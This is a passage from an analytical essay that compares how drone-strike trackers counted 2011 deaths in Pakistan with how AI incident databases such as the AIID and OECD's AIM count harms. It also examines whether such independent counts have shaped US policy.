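The clinic looked for new sources only to replace articles behind broken links. For each strike it kept the lowest and highest figures in the sources, unless a later report had clearly replaced a figure or the figure was an obvious typing error. If the sources disagreed about whether the dead were civilians or militants, the clinic included them in the maximum for both groups and the minimum for neither. Grut gave Singh the example of a strike on 7 January 2011 with four to six dead, which the clinic recorded as 0–6 civilians and 0–6 militants. This is why the clinic's minimum counts of civilians and militants don't add up to its minimum total.

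The clinic also invited each tracker to reply. Chris Woods of the Bureau responded on individual strikes, and each side changed some figures as a result. Where they still disagreed, the clinic included the Bureau's answer in the strike-by-strike dataset that Grut and Shah published with their report. Bill Roggio of the Long War Journal discussed his methods at length but did not respond strike by strike. Peter Bergen of New America declined to talk, writing that any questions "should be answered by what is on the site".

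| Count for 2011 | Everyone killed | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia | 456–661 | 72–155 |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 473–669 | 68–157 |
| Long War Journal | 435 | 30 |
| New America | 366–599 | 3–9 |

New America also had an "unknown" column. Columbia tallied the column's entries at 32 to 66 people, while New America's own total was 27 to 58. The trackers' death totals were fairly close, so they disagreed mostly about who the dead were.

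Columbia's count was bound to resemble the Bureau's, because Columbia pooled everyone's sources and the Bureau had usually listed the most. Both also counted disputed civilians as 0–X, and they had already corrected each other's figures. Their near-match is good evidence that the Bureau had summarised the available reports faithfully, but much weaker evidence that the reports were right.

Grut and Shah wrote that they had recounted reports, not deaths, and that their figures were not a reliable guide to how many civilians the strikes had killed. According to an internal Pakistani government record of drone strikes, which the Bureau of Investigative Journalism published in 2014, the 7 January strike hit a motorcycle and killed one "local". If that record is correct, Columbia's total of four to six dead accurately summarized the reports, but the reports were wrong.

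### Where "2,300 percent more" came from

The Columbia Human Rights Clinic announced in its press release, *Drone strike casualty estimates likely understated*, that it had found 2,300 percent more civilian deaths than New America. This percentage compares the two minimum figures. Columbia's 72 is 69 more than New America's 3, and 69 is 2,300 percent of 3.

The arithmetic is right, but percentages change sharply when the starting number is this small. If New America had listed one more civilian, the figure would have been 1,700 percent. The count of three was also very new. Until late August 2012, New America had no "civilian" category for these strikes, only "militants", "militant leaders" and "others", and it had counted at least 16 "others". Columbia's count was 350 percent higher than those 16.

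The full report includes a fairer comparison that the press release left out. New America counted at least 3 civilians and 27 unknowns, or 30 in total. Columbia's 72 is 140 percent higher, which is still a big gap and the same as its gap with the Long War Journal.

The figure's meaning also changed as it spread. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Counting the bodies in the Pakistani drone campaign* called New America's count "an underestimate of 2,300%". An underestimate can't exceed 100 percent, which would mean the tracker missed everybody. New America counted three of 72 deaths, an underestimate of about 96 percent. "New America listed three of the 72 civilians" would have been shorter than either version and much harder to misstate.

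### Four causes of disagreement

Some trackers read more than others. The Long War Journal often relied on one or two articles for a strike, New America used more, and the Bureau usually used the most. On 30 October 2011, missiles hit a vehicle in Datta Khel, in North Waziristan. Anonymous officials said that all the dead were militants, while local people said that four were chromite miners.

| Tracker | Sources | Entry for 30 October |
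|---|---|---|
| Long War Journal | 2 | 6 militants |
| New America | 6 | 3–6 unknown |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 12 | 4–6 killed, including 4 civilians |

Columbia agreed with the Bureau about the four miners but described the evidence on the other two as weak, since only anonymous officials had identified them. An extra article can contain a lower figure as easily as a higher one, so a tracker that reads widely ends up with wider ranges, not necessarily higher counts.

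The Bureau of Investigative Journalism also used material that had never appeared in the press. Its *Drones untangling the data* (2011) describes information from the legal charity Reprieve and lawyers in Pakistan, which indicated that children had died in many strikes where the first reports mentioned only militants. The Bureau's own researchers in Waziristan investigated a strike on 6 May 2011 and reported 18 dead, including six civilians, whom they named. A US official insisted that the target was a vehicle carrying explosives and nearly ten armed men. Columbia used the Bureau's field research because it judged it at least as credible as the usual press report, but New America and the Long War Journal did not use it. The Associated Press later sent its own reporters, who also found that six civilians had died, along with ten Taliban. Even this good fieldwork did not settle the count, because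 the internal Pakistani record lists only seven dead for that strike, all militants from Punjab.

Trackers also disagreed because some of them stopped following reports on a strike too soon. For a strike on a car on 15 June 2011, the Long War Journal recorded five dead militants and cited the newspaper Dawn. Two days later Dawn identified four of the dead as civilians, but the Journal did not update its article. The Bureau's entry now describes all the dead as civilians, including a pharmacist, his teenage assistant and a driver for the state water and power authority. Roggio told the clinic that he sometimes updated his totals without publishing a new article, so the Journal may have corrected its total without publishing the change.

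A tracker that reads only the first day's news can miss a strike entirely. An attack on 26 October 2011 killed 13 to 22 people, but reports of it did not appear until two days later, after the injured had reached a hospital. New America had no entry for the attack.

Finally, trackers discarded figures from sources they had listed. On 11 July 2011 there were two strikes, one with at least five dead and one with at least ten. New America gave a minimum of seven for both together, based on a BBC article that reported seven deaths but covered only one of the strikes. This may have been a mistake. The Long War Journal discarded figures on purpose, because it wanted a single number. Roggio gave the example of a strike for which the Chinese agency Xinhua reported 11 deaths and Agence France-Presse reported 12. He used 12 because the French report was slightly later and he trusted the agency more.

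Roggio's choice was sensible and hardly matters when the difference is one, but such a choice matters more when it concerns who the dead were. New America at first cited the Afghan news agency Pajhwok for several strikes without counting the civilian deaths that Pajhwok reported. When it revised its data, it deleted the references to Pajhwok and left the counts unchanged. Its entries then matched the sources they cited, but readers could no longer see that Pajhwok had disagreed.

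### The strike on the Datta Khel meeting

Much of the disagreement over civilian casualties in 2011 comes from a single strike on 17 March. Men in Datta Khel had gathered for a jirga, a traditional meeting to settle disputes. *Drone Strikes on a Jirga in Datta Khel* (2013), a reconstruction by the research group Forensic Architecture, reports that they were debating payment for the right to mine chromite. Witnesses told researchers from Stanford and NYU that the men sat in two large circles about 12 feet apart. The first missile hit one circle at around 10.45 am, and at least one later missile hit the other.

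The Long War Journal's *US Predators strike again in al Qaeda stronghold of Datta Khel* (2011) collected the first reports on the day of the strike. The table adds later accounts from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's record.

| Account | Killed | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Geo TV, same day | 14 | Militants |
| Al Jazeera, same day | 35 | Taliban fighters |
| Dawn and Reuters, same day | 22–25 | Not specified |
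| Taliban sources, in the Express Tribune | 26 | 12 were Taliban members |
| Associated Press investigation, February 2012 | 42, from a farmer who counted the caskets | 4 appeared to be Taliban |
| US officials, replying to the Associated Press | About half of what villagers reported | Legitimate targets |
| Internal Pakistani record, published 2014 | 41 | Feared to be all local tribesmen |

By the evening of the strike, the provincial governor and the head of the army had both said the missiles hit a peaceful tribal meeting. American officials never accepted this. One told The New York Times, "These people weren't gathering for a bake sale." Brigadier Abdullah Dogar, who commanded Pakistani forces in Waziristan at the time, said the army had known about the meeting ten days in advance. He thought one or two Taliban might have been there.

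The Long War Journal's article on the Datta Khel strike reported the conflicting claims without choosing between them, so Columbia recorded 14 to 35 dead, of whom anywhere from none to all were civilians. The Journal's yearly totals contain only single figures, however, so its editors must have chosen one for the strike. Columbia's tally of all the Journal's 2011 articles came to 3 to 38 civilian deaths, or exactly three without Datta Khel. The Journal's own total for the year was 30, so if it otherwise followed the articles, about 27 of those deaths came from Datta Khel.

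New America put the strike in its "unknown" category and listed only officials as the original sources. "Unknown" was a fair description on the evening of 17 March, but it was much harder to defend in the autumn of 2012, when the same material included statements by Pakistan's prime minister, foreign secretary and ambassador in Washington, interviews with named villagers, the Bureau's fieldwork and sworn statements filed in a London court. Grut and Shah approved of an "unknown" category in general but thought this use of it made the year's civilian count unrealistically low.

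The Bureau's record suggests that Grut and Shah's 24 well-identified civilians were the 18 its researchers had named, five more named in the London court papers, and the leader of the jirga, Malik Daud Khan, whom several sources named.

The Bureau's final entry gives 26 to 42 dead, including 19 to 41 civilians. By then it had named 32 people as civilians, 13 more than its minimum. Some of the 32 may be the same man listed under two spellings. The minimum may also reflect the lowest credible report, which stays in the range even after better evidence arrives.

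The Airwars entry, last updated on 7 May 2026, gives a toll of up to 50 and lists 33 named victims, all of them civilians according to the sources that named them. One of the 33 appears to be Sharabat Khan. The same entry describes him as either a local militant or the holder of the lease on the mine, and the Long War Journal's first report called him a senior lieutenant of the local Taliban commander. He could have been both a militant and the leaseholder. After fifteen years, the evidence has established his name and that he probably died there, but not whether he should be counted as a civilian or a militant.

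### How well anyone had identified the dead

Grut and Shah also graded the evidence on who each person was. An identification was strong if a source named the person or if an independent investigation on the ground supported the label. It was medium if it came from several original sources, such as an official and a resident, and weak if it came from one. They counted any number of unnamed residents as one source, and did the same for anonymous officials. The clinic didn't publish totals for the medium grade, so those in the table were calculated by subtraction.

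| Identification | Civilians | Militants |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 56 | 105 |
| Medium | 14–26 | 112–238 |
| Weak | 2–73 | 113–232 |
| Total | 72–155 | 330–575 |

Sources named 52 of the 56 strongly identified civilians. The only evidence for 100 to 219 of the militants was the word of anonymous officials, and the reports contained no other information about 36 to 71 of them. New America and the Long War Journal had therefore counted many weakly identified militants while leaving out civilians whose names had appeared in print.

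The evidence doesn't show that the officials were usually wrong. Relatives of dead civilians have good reasons to publicise their names, whereas armed groups sometimes remove bodies to hide who died. The independent investigations supported the label for 71 militants and 16 civilians. Most of the people the investigators could classify were therefore militants, although the sites they checked weren't a random sample. A published name also doesn't prove that the person died. The press reported the death of Hakimullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban, several times while he was alive, and the deaths of 23 of the 34 militants whom sources named in 2011 were unconfirmed.

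The grades are useful mainly because they show the strength of the evidence separately from the count. A reader can accept that 72 civilians is the right minimum for what the press and investigators reported, and still see that the evidence is good for 56 of them and thin for a few.

### Who corrected their data

The Bureau corrected its figures during the recount, and Columbia corrected some of its own in response. New America never commented on the findings, but it told Columbia that it was reviewing them. About two weeks later, in late August 2012, it changed several of the entries that Columbia had queried and replaced "others" with "civilian" and "unknown". It later added the strike of 26 October. Columbia could not tell whether its criticism had led to the August changes, but the timing makes it likely.

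When Singh compared the trackers again in July 2013, the civilian figures for 2011 looked very different.

| Civilians killed in 2011 | Autumn 2012 | July 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 68–157 | 52–146 |
| Long War Journal | 30 | 30 |
| New America | 3–9 | 57–65 |

New America's minimum had risen from 3 to 57 and was now higher than the Bureau's. Columbia's 72 is only 26 percent higher than 57.

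Between Columbia's tally and July 2013, New America's minimum for civilians rose by 54, while its minimum for militants fell by 28 and its minimum for everyone killed rose by 26. The minimum for "unknown" was 32 both times, so the extra civilians did not simply come from that column. On balance, about half of them replaced people New America had called militants, and the other half were deaths its minimum had left out.

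By contrast, the Bureau lowered its minimum for civilians killed from 68 to 52, and its minimum for everyone killed from 473 in 2012 to 447 in July 2013 and 363 in the final version. Part of the later drop probably comes from the internal Pakistani record, which gave lower tolls than the press for several strikes. The Bureau read the most sources and ended with the widest range, 363 to 666 deaths.

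Anyone who compared the minimum figures in October 2012 would have concluded that New America had missed nearly every reported civilian death. Nine months later, the same comparison would have suggested that the Bureau was the more cautious of the two, although the strikes and most of the reports were the same.

### One search of two AI databases

In the nearest equivalent for AI, Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's monitor (AIM) for chatbot self-harm cases. They inspected the matches and set aside duplicates, safety tests and composite narratives.

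| | AIID | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| All matches, 2024 | 2 | 8 |
| All matches, 2025 | 12 | 77 |
| Individual cases, 2024 | 2 | 1 |
| Individual cases, 2025 | 6 | 3 |

AIM had four times as many matches as the AIID in 2024 and more than six times as many in 2025, but only half as many individual cases in both years. From 2024 to 2025, raw matches rose sixfold in the AIID and almost tenfold in AIM, while individual cases tripled in both. There were so few cases that the tripling could easily be chance. Still, a journalist who charted AIM's raw matches would have reported a rise about three times as steep as the rise in individual cases.

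Mengesha and colleagues searched the two databases differently, so some of the difference may come from the searches. For the AIID, they used a purpose-built tool in which a language model compares every incident with the question and estimates how many harms each entry represents. They had checked the tool against human assessors on two other questions, which is too few to prove much. AIM doesn't offer a bulk download, so they exported up to 100 results at a time, joined the files and analysed them separately with a language model.

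They also filtered AIM before exporting, keeping only American incidents that involved chatbots or content generation and led to death, injury or psychological harm. AIM's software fills in those fields, so if it had labeled a relevant case with the wrong country or type of harm, the filter would have removed the case before anyone looked at it. The AIID search had no such filter, which may be one reason it found more individual cases.

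### Why AIM had more entries and fewer cases

The way AIM collects incidents, as the OECD describes it, explains most of the extra entries. Its supplier, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events, about 1,000 of which concern AI. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest. Another model writes the title, summary and most of the other fields from three of the articles.

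AIM tries to catch duplicates. For each new event, the software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a language model decides whether any of them belong together. But AIM's four-day window still applies, and the OECD warns that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". Coverage of chatbot suicides often continues through a lawsuit and a settlement. If a teenager dies in March, the family sues in October and the company settles a year later, the summaries will be about different things, and the similarity check could easily treat them as three events.

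The OECD switched to its current method in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older entries, which it had originally sorted with traditional machine learning. If it had not finished reclassifying the 2024 entries when Mengesha and colleagues exported them, some of the rise from 8 matches to 77 could be due to the change in method.

The AIID relies on people both to submit articles and to group them by incident. Its 123 named contributors had made 4,932 submissions by 2026, and anonymous contributors had made another 934. Editors decide by hand whether an article describes a new incident or belongs with an old one, so a lawsuit over a death usually ends up in the same record as the death. The weakness is that editors never see a case that no volunteer submits.

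Even in a database edited by people, one entry doesn't always mean one harm. Three of the AIID's 12 matches for 2025 are composite narratives. They cover a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and a study of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other dangers. The tool estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, nearly all of them from the OpenAI statement and the study. The same entries can therefore support a count of 12, 6 or more than 10,000.

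The AI databases disagree about which events belong on the list, whereas the trackers of drone strikes had nearly the same list and disputed what had happened in each event.

### What happens when researchers merge the databases

Around the middle of 2026, AIM listed 14,530 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times the AIID's 1,460 incidents. The AIID had grown by about half since March 2025, or about one incident a day. The OECD's page gives AIM's growth as around 10 new incidents and hazards a day in one place and an average of 30 in another.

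Researchers who want more data often combine the two with AIAAIC, the other large public repository. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) studied how organisations respond to incidents, using one article for each of 1,200 entries from the AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from AIM. The paper states that it did not remove incidents that appeared in more than one repository. These duplicates do limited damage because the paper reports results for each repository separately. For example, the response types it added to an existing classification made up 37 percent of the labels in the AIID and 42 percent in AIM.

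Duplicates inside AIM are the bigger worry. Popchanovska and colleagues write that a repository "may occasionally list the same event twice". When Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and composite narratives from AIM's 77 matches for 2025 in the self-harm search, only three remained. Duplicates seem to be more common than "occasionally" suggests, though self-harm may be an unusually bad case because the lawsuits attract so much coverage.

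Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, excluded duplicates when compiling their set of 1,331 incidents involving children, but they don't explain in their methods section how they decided that two entries were the same incident. The dates would not have helped much, since those they took from the AIID and AIAAIC gave only a year. Of the 1,331 incidents, 1,143 came from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. Because AIM supplied 86 percent of the incidents, patterns in the combined data mostly reflect patterns in AIM.

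Jiao and colleagues had two people code the incidents and measured their agreement on a random sample of 150. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the coders scored 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure. This is a good check on the labels, and the researchers are properly cautious about the lower score. It does not test whether reports of the same incident were matched, because two coders can agree perfectly on how to label an incident that is in the dataset twice.

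### What a recount of AI trackers would need

A recount like Columbia's would take little effort. In a few weeks, two people could read all 99 matches that the self-harm search found across both databases and both years, along with their sources. To get a shared sample, they would need to run the same search on every database for the same dates, without any filter that depends on a database's own labels. They should pool the source documents as well as the entries, as Columbia did, and then decide what each database could have recorded from that material. Otherwise they can't tell whether a case is missing from a database because the article was never collected or because it was collected and rejected.

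The databases would also need shared identifiers. Even the drone trackers lacked them. The Datta Khel strike is Ob202 in the Bureau's data and strike 21 in Columbia's. Researchers could match the two records by date and place, but New America's error over 11 July shows how easily two strikes on the same day can be mistaken for one. AI incidents often have no exact place, and the recorded date may be that of a death, a lawsuit or an article. Each identifier should refer to the underlying event, and every lawsuit or settlement over that event should carry it. For the self-harm cases, a court docket number would be a good start, because it is public and unique. The trackers would need to agree on a number for cases that never reached a court.

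Trackers should answer the recount's queries event by event. Roggio's long conversation with Columbia explained his approach but didn't change the record of any disputed strike, whereas the Bureau's replies led to changes in both datasets. An AI tracker could answer each query by merging two entries, splitting one, correcting a field or giving a reason to make no change. Whoever runs the recount should also publish the answers they don't accept, as Columbia did with the Bureau's. For AIM, somebody at the OECD would need the authority to overrule the software, since a language model that has wrongly split a case will probably do it again.

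A public change log would have prevented a lot of argument over New America's figures. Its minimum for 2011 went from 16 "others" to 3 civilians to 57 in less than a year, and anyone quoting one of those numbers could correctly cite New America. A log needs the date of each change, the old and new values, the source and the reason. The reason matters most, because a total can rise after new evidence, a corrected mistake or a new rule, and readers learn about the harm only from the first two. AIM's log would also have to list changes of model and prompt. Without them, a researcher comparing 2024 with 2025 can't tell how much of the increase came from the November 2024 software update.

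## Whether independent counts change policy

Most monitors want their records to lead governments to kill fewer civilians. In its article for CIPS, Airwars argues that understanding where and how civilians are harmed can provide "the ultimate check" on the violence of modern war. Its main example is a declaration on the use of explosive weapons in populated areas, which more than 80 states have joined since November 2022. Documentation groups, diplomats, researchers and campaigners had pressed for it for years, and the signatories accepted that better data would help them avoid civilian harm. But Airwars concedes that the declaration has not curbed the widespread use of these weapons. Britain still admits to killing only one civilian in its decade-long campaign against Islamic State.

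A policy that follows a count may have had other causes. The United States is a good test case because its officials' documents and speeches show where they took notice of outside monitors.

### From denial to an executive order

In June 2011 John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said that American drones had not caused "a single collateral death" in a year. Singh later compared this claim with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's counts of 84 to 193 civilian deaths in Pakistan in 2010 and 52 to 146 in 2011. By August 2011 the dispute over the CIA's figures was in a New York Times headline. Outside reports had made the denial hard to defend in public, but officials did not back away from it for almost two years.

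In a May 2013 speech, published by the White House as *President Obama Speaks on the U.S. Counterterrorism Strategy* (2013), Obama acknowledged a "wide gap" between American assessments of civilian casualties and "nongovernmental reports", and called it a "hard fact" that U.S. strikes had killed civilians. No president had formally admitted this before, according to *Out of the Shadows*, by Moorehead, Hussein and Alhariri (2017). The speech is direct evidence that Obama felt he had to answer a question raised by outside reports.

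Obama's speech is much weaker evidence that independent counts changed the rules for strikes. He had signed new guidance the day before, and said that no strike outside the Afghan war zone could go ahead without "near-certainty" that it would not kill or injure civilians. He didn't credit anyone's count for that standard. He also used the outside figures to defend himself, arguing that terrorists had killed far more Muslims than "any estimate of civilian casualties from drone strikes".

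The monitors did give outsiders a way to check the new standard. In 2015 the military analyst Larry Lewis used data from the Bureau and New America to argue that strikes had improved but still fell short of it. His War on the Rocks article, *We Need an Independent Review of Drone Strikes*, credits a different kind of study with changing military practice in Afghanistan. Between 2006 and 2009, American forces investigated incidents one at a time and revised their guidance after each, but kept making similar mistakes. Lewis thinks they stopped repeating them only after General Petraeus requested a classified review of all potential civilian casualty incidents over several years. Lewis helped write that review, so he is not a neutral judge of it. But the review team had access to classified material and a commander who had asked for its findings, and no outside tracker had either.

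The clearest sign of the monitors' influence is the White House's *Executive Order 13732* (2016). Obama told agencies to consider credible information from nongovernmental organisations when investigating civilian deaths. He also told the Director of National Intelligence to publish yearly figures for strikes outside war zones and, where feasible, to address the general reasons why these differed from credible outside reports, a comparison that depended on someone outside government counting.

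The counts were only one source of pressure on the government. Moorehead and colleagues attribute the disclosures that began in 2010 to lawsuits and to heavy domestic and international demands for transparency. They also show that people outside government need a tracker's list to calculate what share of strikes the government has acknowledged. By May 2017 it had specifically acknowledged about 153 strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen, roughly one in five of the 721 the Bureau had recorded.

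### What remained after 2019

In March 2019, the White House's *Executive Order 13862* (2019) revoked only the section of Obama's order on yearly figures, on the grounds that Congress now required a similar report from the Pentagon. But the report for Congress covers only military operations, while Obama's covered the whole government, including the CIA. As a result, no annual public report has to include civilians killed by the CIA.

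Congress had created its requirement in section 1057 of the defence act for 2018. Human Rights First, an American advocacy group, said it had campaigned for the measure, including a duty to take credible nongovernmental reports into account. Campaigners have an interest in claiming credit, but InterAction, an alliance of aid organisations, also described the law as requiring the Pentagon to use outside sources to account for differences between figures. A writer for Just Security cited Airwars' finding of a sharp rise in civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria in 2017 to urge Congress to examine the Pentagon's first report closely. Congress had already passed the law by then, so this citation isn't evidence that Airwars' data led to it.

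The report on 2025 is a good test of what these duties achieve. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, submitted it on 10 August 2026, more than three months after the legal deadline, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (Department of War, 2026) acknowledges 153 deaths and 243 injuries from three strikes in Yemen. It adds that commanders are assessing 15 more incidents there because of reports from nongovernmental organisations.

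It also contains the best evidence that outsiders can change an official count. The US military had acknowledged killing a woman and a child near El Burr, Somalia, on 1 April 2018. After civil society groups sent in more information, US Africa Command opened a new assessment, examined the strike footage with new methods and interviewed more people. It concluded that the strike had also killed a teenage boy. Officials themselves say the groups' information led to the change, so the link doesn't have to be inferred from the timing. But the correction took about seven years and added one death to the count.

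The Pentagon's explanation of why its figures differ from outside counts is much less useful. It is a general paragraph about different information and methods, and it doesn't compare any two figures. Costs of War, a research project at Brown University, counted 208 civilian deaths in the same Yemen campaign, and an official told The Intercept (2026) that the Pentagon's figures were "lowball numbers". The Pentagon's figures are also inconsistent. A table lists 68 killed and 47 injured in a strike near Saada, but the text below it reverses the two numbers. If the text is right, the total for Yemen is 132 deaths, not 153.

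The Pentagon's count includes no deaths from American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, as CBS News noted in *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). The military assessed that those strikes caused no civilian casualties. A military that must publish a count of civilian deaths can still decide whom to classify as a civilian.

### The 2022 plan and what happened to it

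In January 2022, shortly after The New York Times published the military's civilian harm assessments, the defence secretary ordered a plan to reduce such harm. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) cites a finding by Congress's audit office that nine studies were "fundamental" to the plan. The think tank RAND, the armed forces and official inspectors had published them between 2013 and 2022, and none came from an independent casualty monitor. Public exposure may explain why the secretary acted when he did, and some of the studies may have drawn on outside reports. Still, the case that monitors directly influenced policy is much weaker here than for the 2016 order.

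The plan contained 133 actions under 11 objectives. By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. It had hired specialists, opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and nearly finished a database for standardised incident reports. Progress had been slow even before the change of administration. The steering committee took until December 2024 to decide which offices were responsible for which actions, and it never met again.

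In February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army secretary separately proposed closing the centre or cutting it heavily. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but the programme shrank. The Army stopped paying for the database, specialists left or moved to other jobs, and one regional command had largely stopped its work on civilian harm by March 2025. The inspector general found that the Pentagon had not fully completed any of the objectives by the end of September 2025, although the Joint Staff said it had completed one.

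*Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the programme. Rose and Allam reported in August that criticism of later civilian deaths might lead to a partial restoration. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that in September the United States sent no delegation to a NATO meeting of a civilian protection group it had co-founded. Meanwhile, *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining staff's work.

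Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026) argue in *From Promise to Peril* that the retreat has contributed to more civilian casualties. That is likely, since commanders warned the inspector general that the cuts raised the risk. It is hard to say how much the retreat contributed, because the United States also fought larger campaigns in Yemen and Iran.

The laws requiring a casualty policy, a civilian protection centre and an annual report outlasted the staff who were supposed to carry them out. Monitors and their allies therefore seem to have had a more lasting effect on what the government must publish than on how it fights.

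### Estimates as false assurance

Grut and Shah, whose Columbia clinic did a recount of the 2011 strikes, feared that outside counts could make policy change less likely. By 2012 a UN expert on extrajudicial executions was citing the trackers' estimates, and scholars were basing further analysis on them. No tracker called its figures definitive, but Grut and Shah thought that readers who mistook the estimates for body counts would get a "false assurance" that they had already considered the harm to people. They feared that demands to end the strikes would then become less urgent, and that an estimate that was too low could help officials justify strikes in new countries.

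Later events only partly support Grut and Shah. Demands for official figures continued, and Obama's 2016 order called for his government to explain why its figures differed from outside counts. The trackers' disagreements may have helped sustain those demands, because it is hard to feel assured by estimates that differ by a factor of ten or more. But Obama did something close to what Grut and Shah feared when he used the existing estimates, and a comparison with deaths from terrorism, to argue that the harm was known and justified.

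False assurance is a bigger danger when one count dominates. The AI Incident Database is better described as a collection of reported cases than as a measure of harm, and Richards and colleagues warn that it isn't a straightforward map of the incidents that occur. But McGregor calls it "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world". Ministers who accepted that description could look at roughly 1,500 incidents worldwide and conclude that AI rarely hurts anyone.

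### Taking the overlap as common ground

When estimates conflict, each side can pick the one it prefers. Singh observed that supporters of drone strikes could quote civilian shares as low as 6 or 8 percent from the Long War Journal and New America, while opponents could quote more than 30 percent from the Bureau and Columbia. She thought neither side was being unreasonable. She proposed looking for where the ranges overlap. For Pakistan in 2011, she left out the Long War Journal as an outlier and suggested that civilians probably made up 8 to 17 percent of the dead.

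The table applies her idea to the figures available at two times. For each share, the low estimate is the lowest civilian count divided by the highest total, and the high estimate is the highest civilian count divided by the lowest total.

| Civilian share of deaths in 2011 | Autumn 2012 figures | July 2013 figures |
|---|---|---|
| New America | 0.5–2.5% | 9–17% |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 10–33% | 8–33% |
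| Columbia | 11–34% | 11–34% |
| Long War Journal | 7% | 7% |
| Overlap of the first three | None | 11–17% |

In autumn 2012 the monitors' estimates did not overlap. They did within nine months, because New America had revised its data. Singh's 8 to 17 percent isn't strictly the overlap, since its lower end comes from the Bureau alone. New America's whole range falls within the Bureau's, so a compromise based on the overlap between those two would have meant adopting New America's range.

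Even a stable overlap between trackers' ranges can be wrong. Suppose 30 of 100 people killed were civilians, but officials told reporters that most of them were militants. One tracker might honestly report 5 to 12 civilians and another 10 to 20. Their ranges overlap at 10 to 12, far below the true 30, because both relied on reporters who had heard the same false claim. Anyone who wanted a lower answer could also publish a low range and pull the overlap down.

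Agreement between the drone trackers is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between the two Gaza estimates, which used different methods. The same caution applies to the two AI databases that Mengesha and colleagues compared, since both depend on news reports.

### Where AI incident data has reached policy

Most claims that AI incident data has influenced policy come from people who collect it. According to McGregor, the OECD based its common reporting framework on earlier work that his team contributed to. He also says the framework prompted work on incident standards at ETSI, a European standards body, and ISO, an international one.

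The first claim is plausible, since McGregor and two colleagues advised the OECD while it was defining its terms. This is evidence that the team's expertise and vocabulary were useful, but not that its counts were. The OECD could have written the same definitions even if the database had held half as many incidents. The claimed influence on ETSI and ISO is more indirect, and McGregor doesn't quote anything from either body's work that came from the database.

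McGregor also reports that the Guardian relied on his team's analysis when it described deepfake fraud as "industrial scale". Richards and colleagues found 44 incidents of attempted or successful scams in the database in March 2025, almost all involving deepfakes. Such records can show which methods fraudsters use and how often reporters come across them, but estimating how many people lose money would require data from banks or the police.

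Academic papers can make the influence on policy sound better established than it is. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) mentions research on the database's role in shaping regulation, but it is citing another study rather than a clause in a law. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests that policymakers could support independent databases to cross-check what companies report. That is a good recommendation, but it isn't evidence that anyone has done it.

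An incident can influence legislation even if the database that records it does not. McGregor welcomes H.R. 9333, the incident reporting bill before Congress, but doesn't claim that its sponsors used his records.

A single incident can reach lawmakers, as one did in Westfield, New Jersey. In October 2023 a high school there learned that students had circulated AI-generated nude images of female classmates. A 14-year-old victim and her mother campaigned for new laws and met lawmakers in Washington. New Jersey committed to drafting legislation, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images.

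Richards and colleagues reconstructed these events from reports in the AI Incident Database, where the case is Incident 597. The family, other parents and the press applied the pressure, and the database recorded it. Even the incident had limited influence, because members reintroduced an existing bill.

### What the database shows about responsibility

Critics of AI incident databases argue that press reports rarely explain why a system failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites two crashes involving the same self-driving vehicle. The harm was similar, but one crash came after unexpected braking and the other after a misread stop sign. A database that recorded only the vehicle and the damage would not show that the two crashes needed different fixes.

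Richards and colleagues accept this criticism but think the same press reports are good evidence of who answers for a failure. They first coded all 962 incidents by developer, deployer and type of victim. Then they read the reports on 48 incidents to which editors had attached a "response", meaning a public statement by the developer or deployer. Finally, they grouped similar incidents and looked for circumstances in which somebody had responded.

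Editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, but only five were official statements of the intended kind. Many of the others recorded reactions from victims, campaigners or lawmakers, or comments journalists got from a company. Even the five official statements contained almost nothing about what the company had learned or would change.

| Who was responsible | Share of all incidents | Share of incidents with a tagged response |
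|---|---|---|
| The same known organisation developed and deployed the system | 45% | 33% |
| Developer and deployer both unknown | 9.4% | 29% |

Richards and colleagues conclude that having an identifiable culprit doesn't make accountability more likely, but the table doesn't quite establish this. When nobody knows who made a deepfake, the maker can't issue a statement, so the tagged responses in those cases come from other people. The high figure for unknown culprits is therefore a useful measure of public demand for action, but it doesn't show whether anyone was held accountable.

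Richards and colleagues' comparisons of similar cases are more informative, though they involve few incidents. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages, the company published a blog post. When another Microsoft incident harmed an organisation, an official investigation opened within a month. Seven of the incidents that drew a response involved a single organisation that had built and deployed a system that harmed its users. In three of these, the organisation faced action under existing law. In most of the other four, the response had little substance. Richards and colleagues call the evidence that organisations get better answers than individuals "tentative", which is right for so few cases.

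Harm from government systems, including wrongful arrests, drew very few responses. The only one found for police systems came from Detroit, which changed its rules on facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. This suggests that courts were a cause of the change, while the database lets researchers see the pattern.

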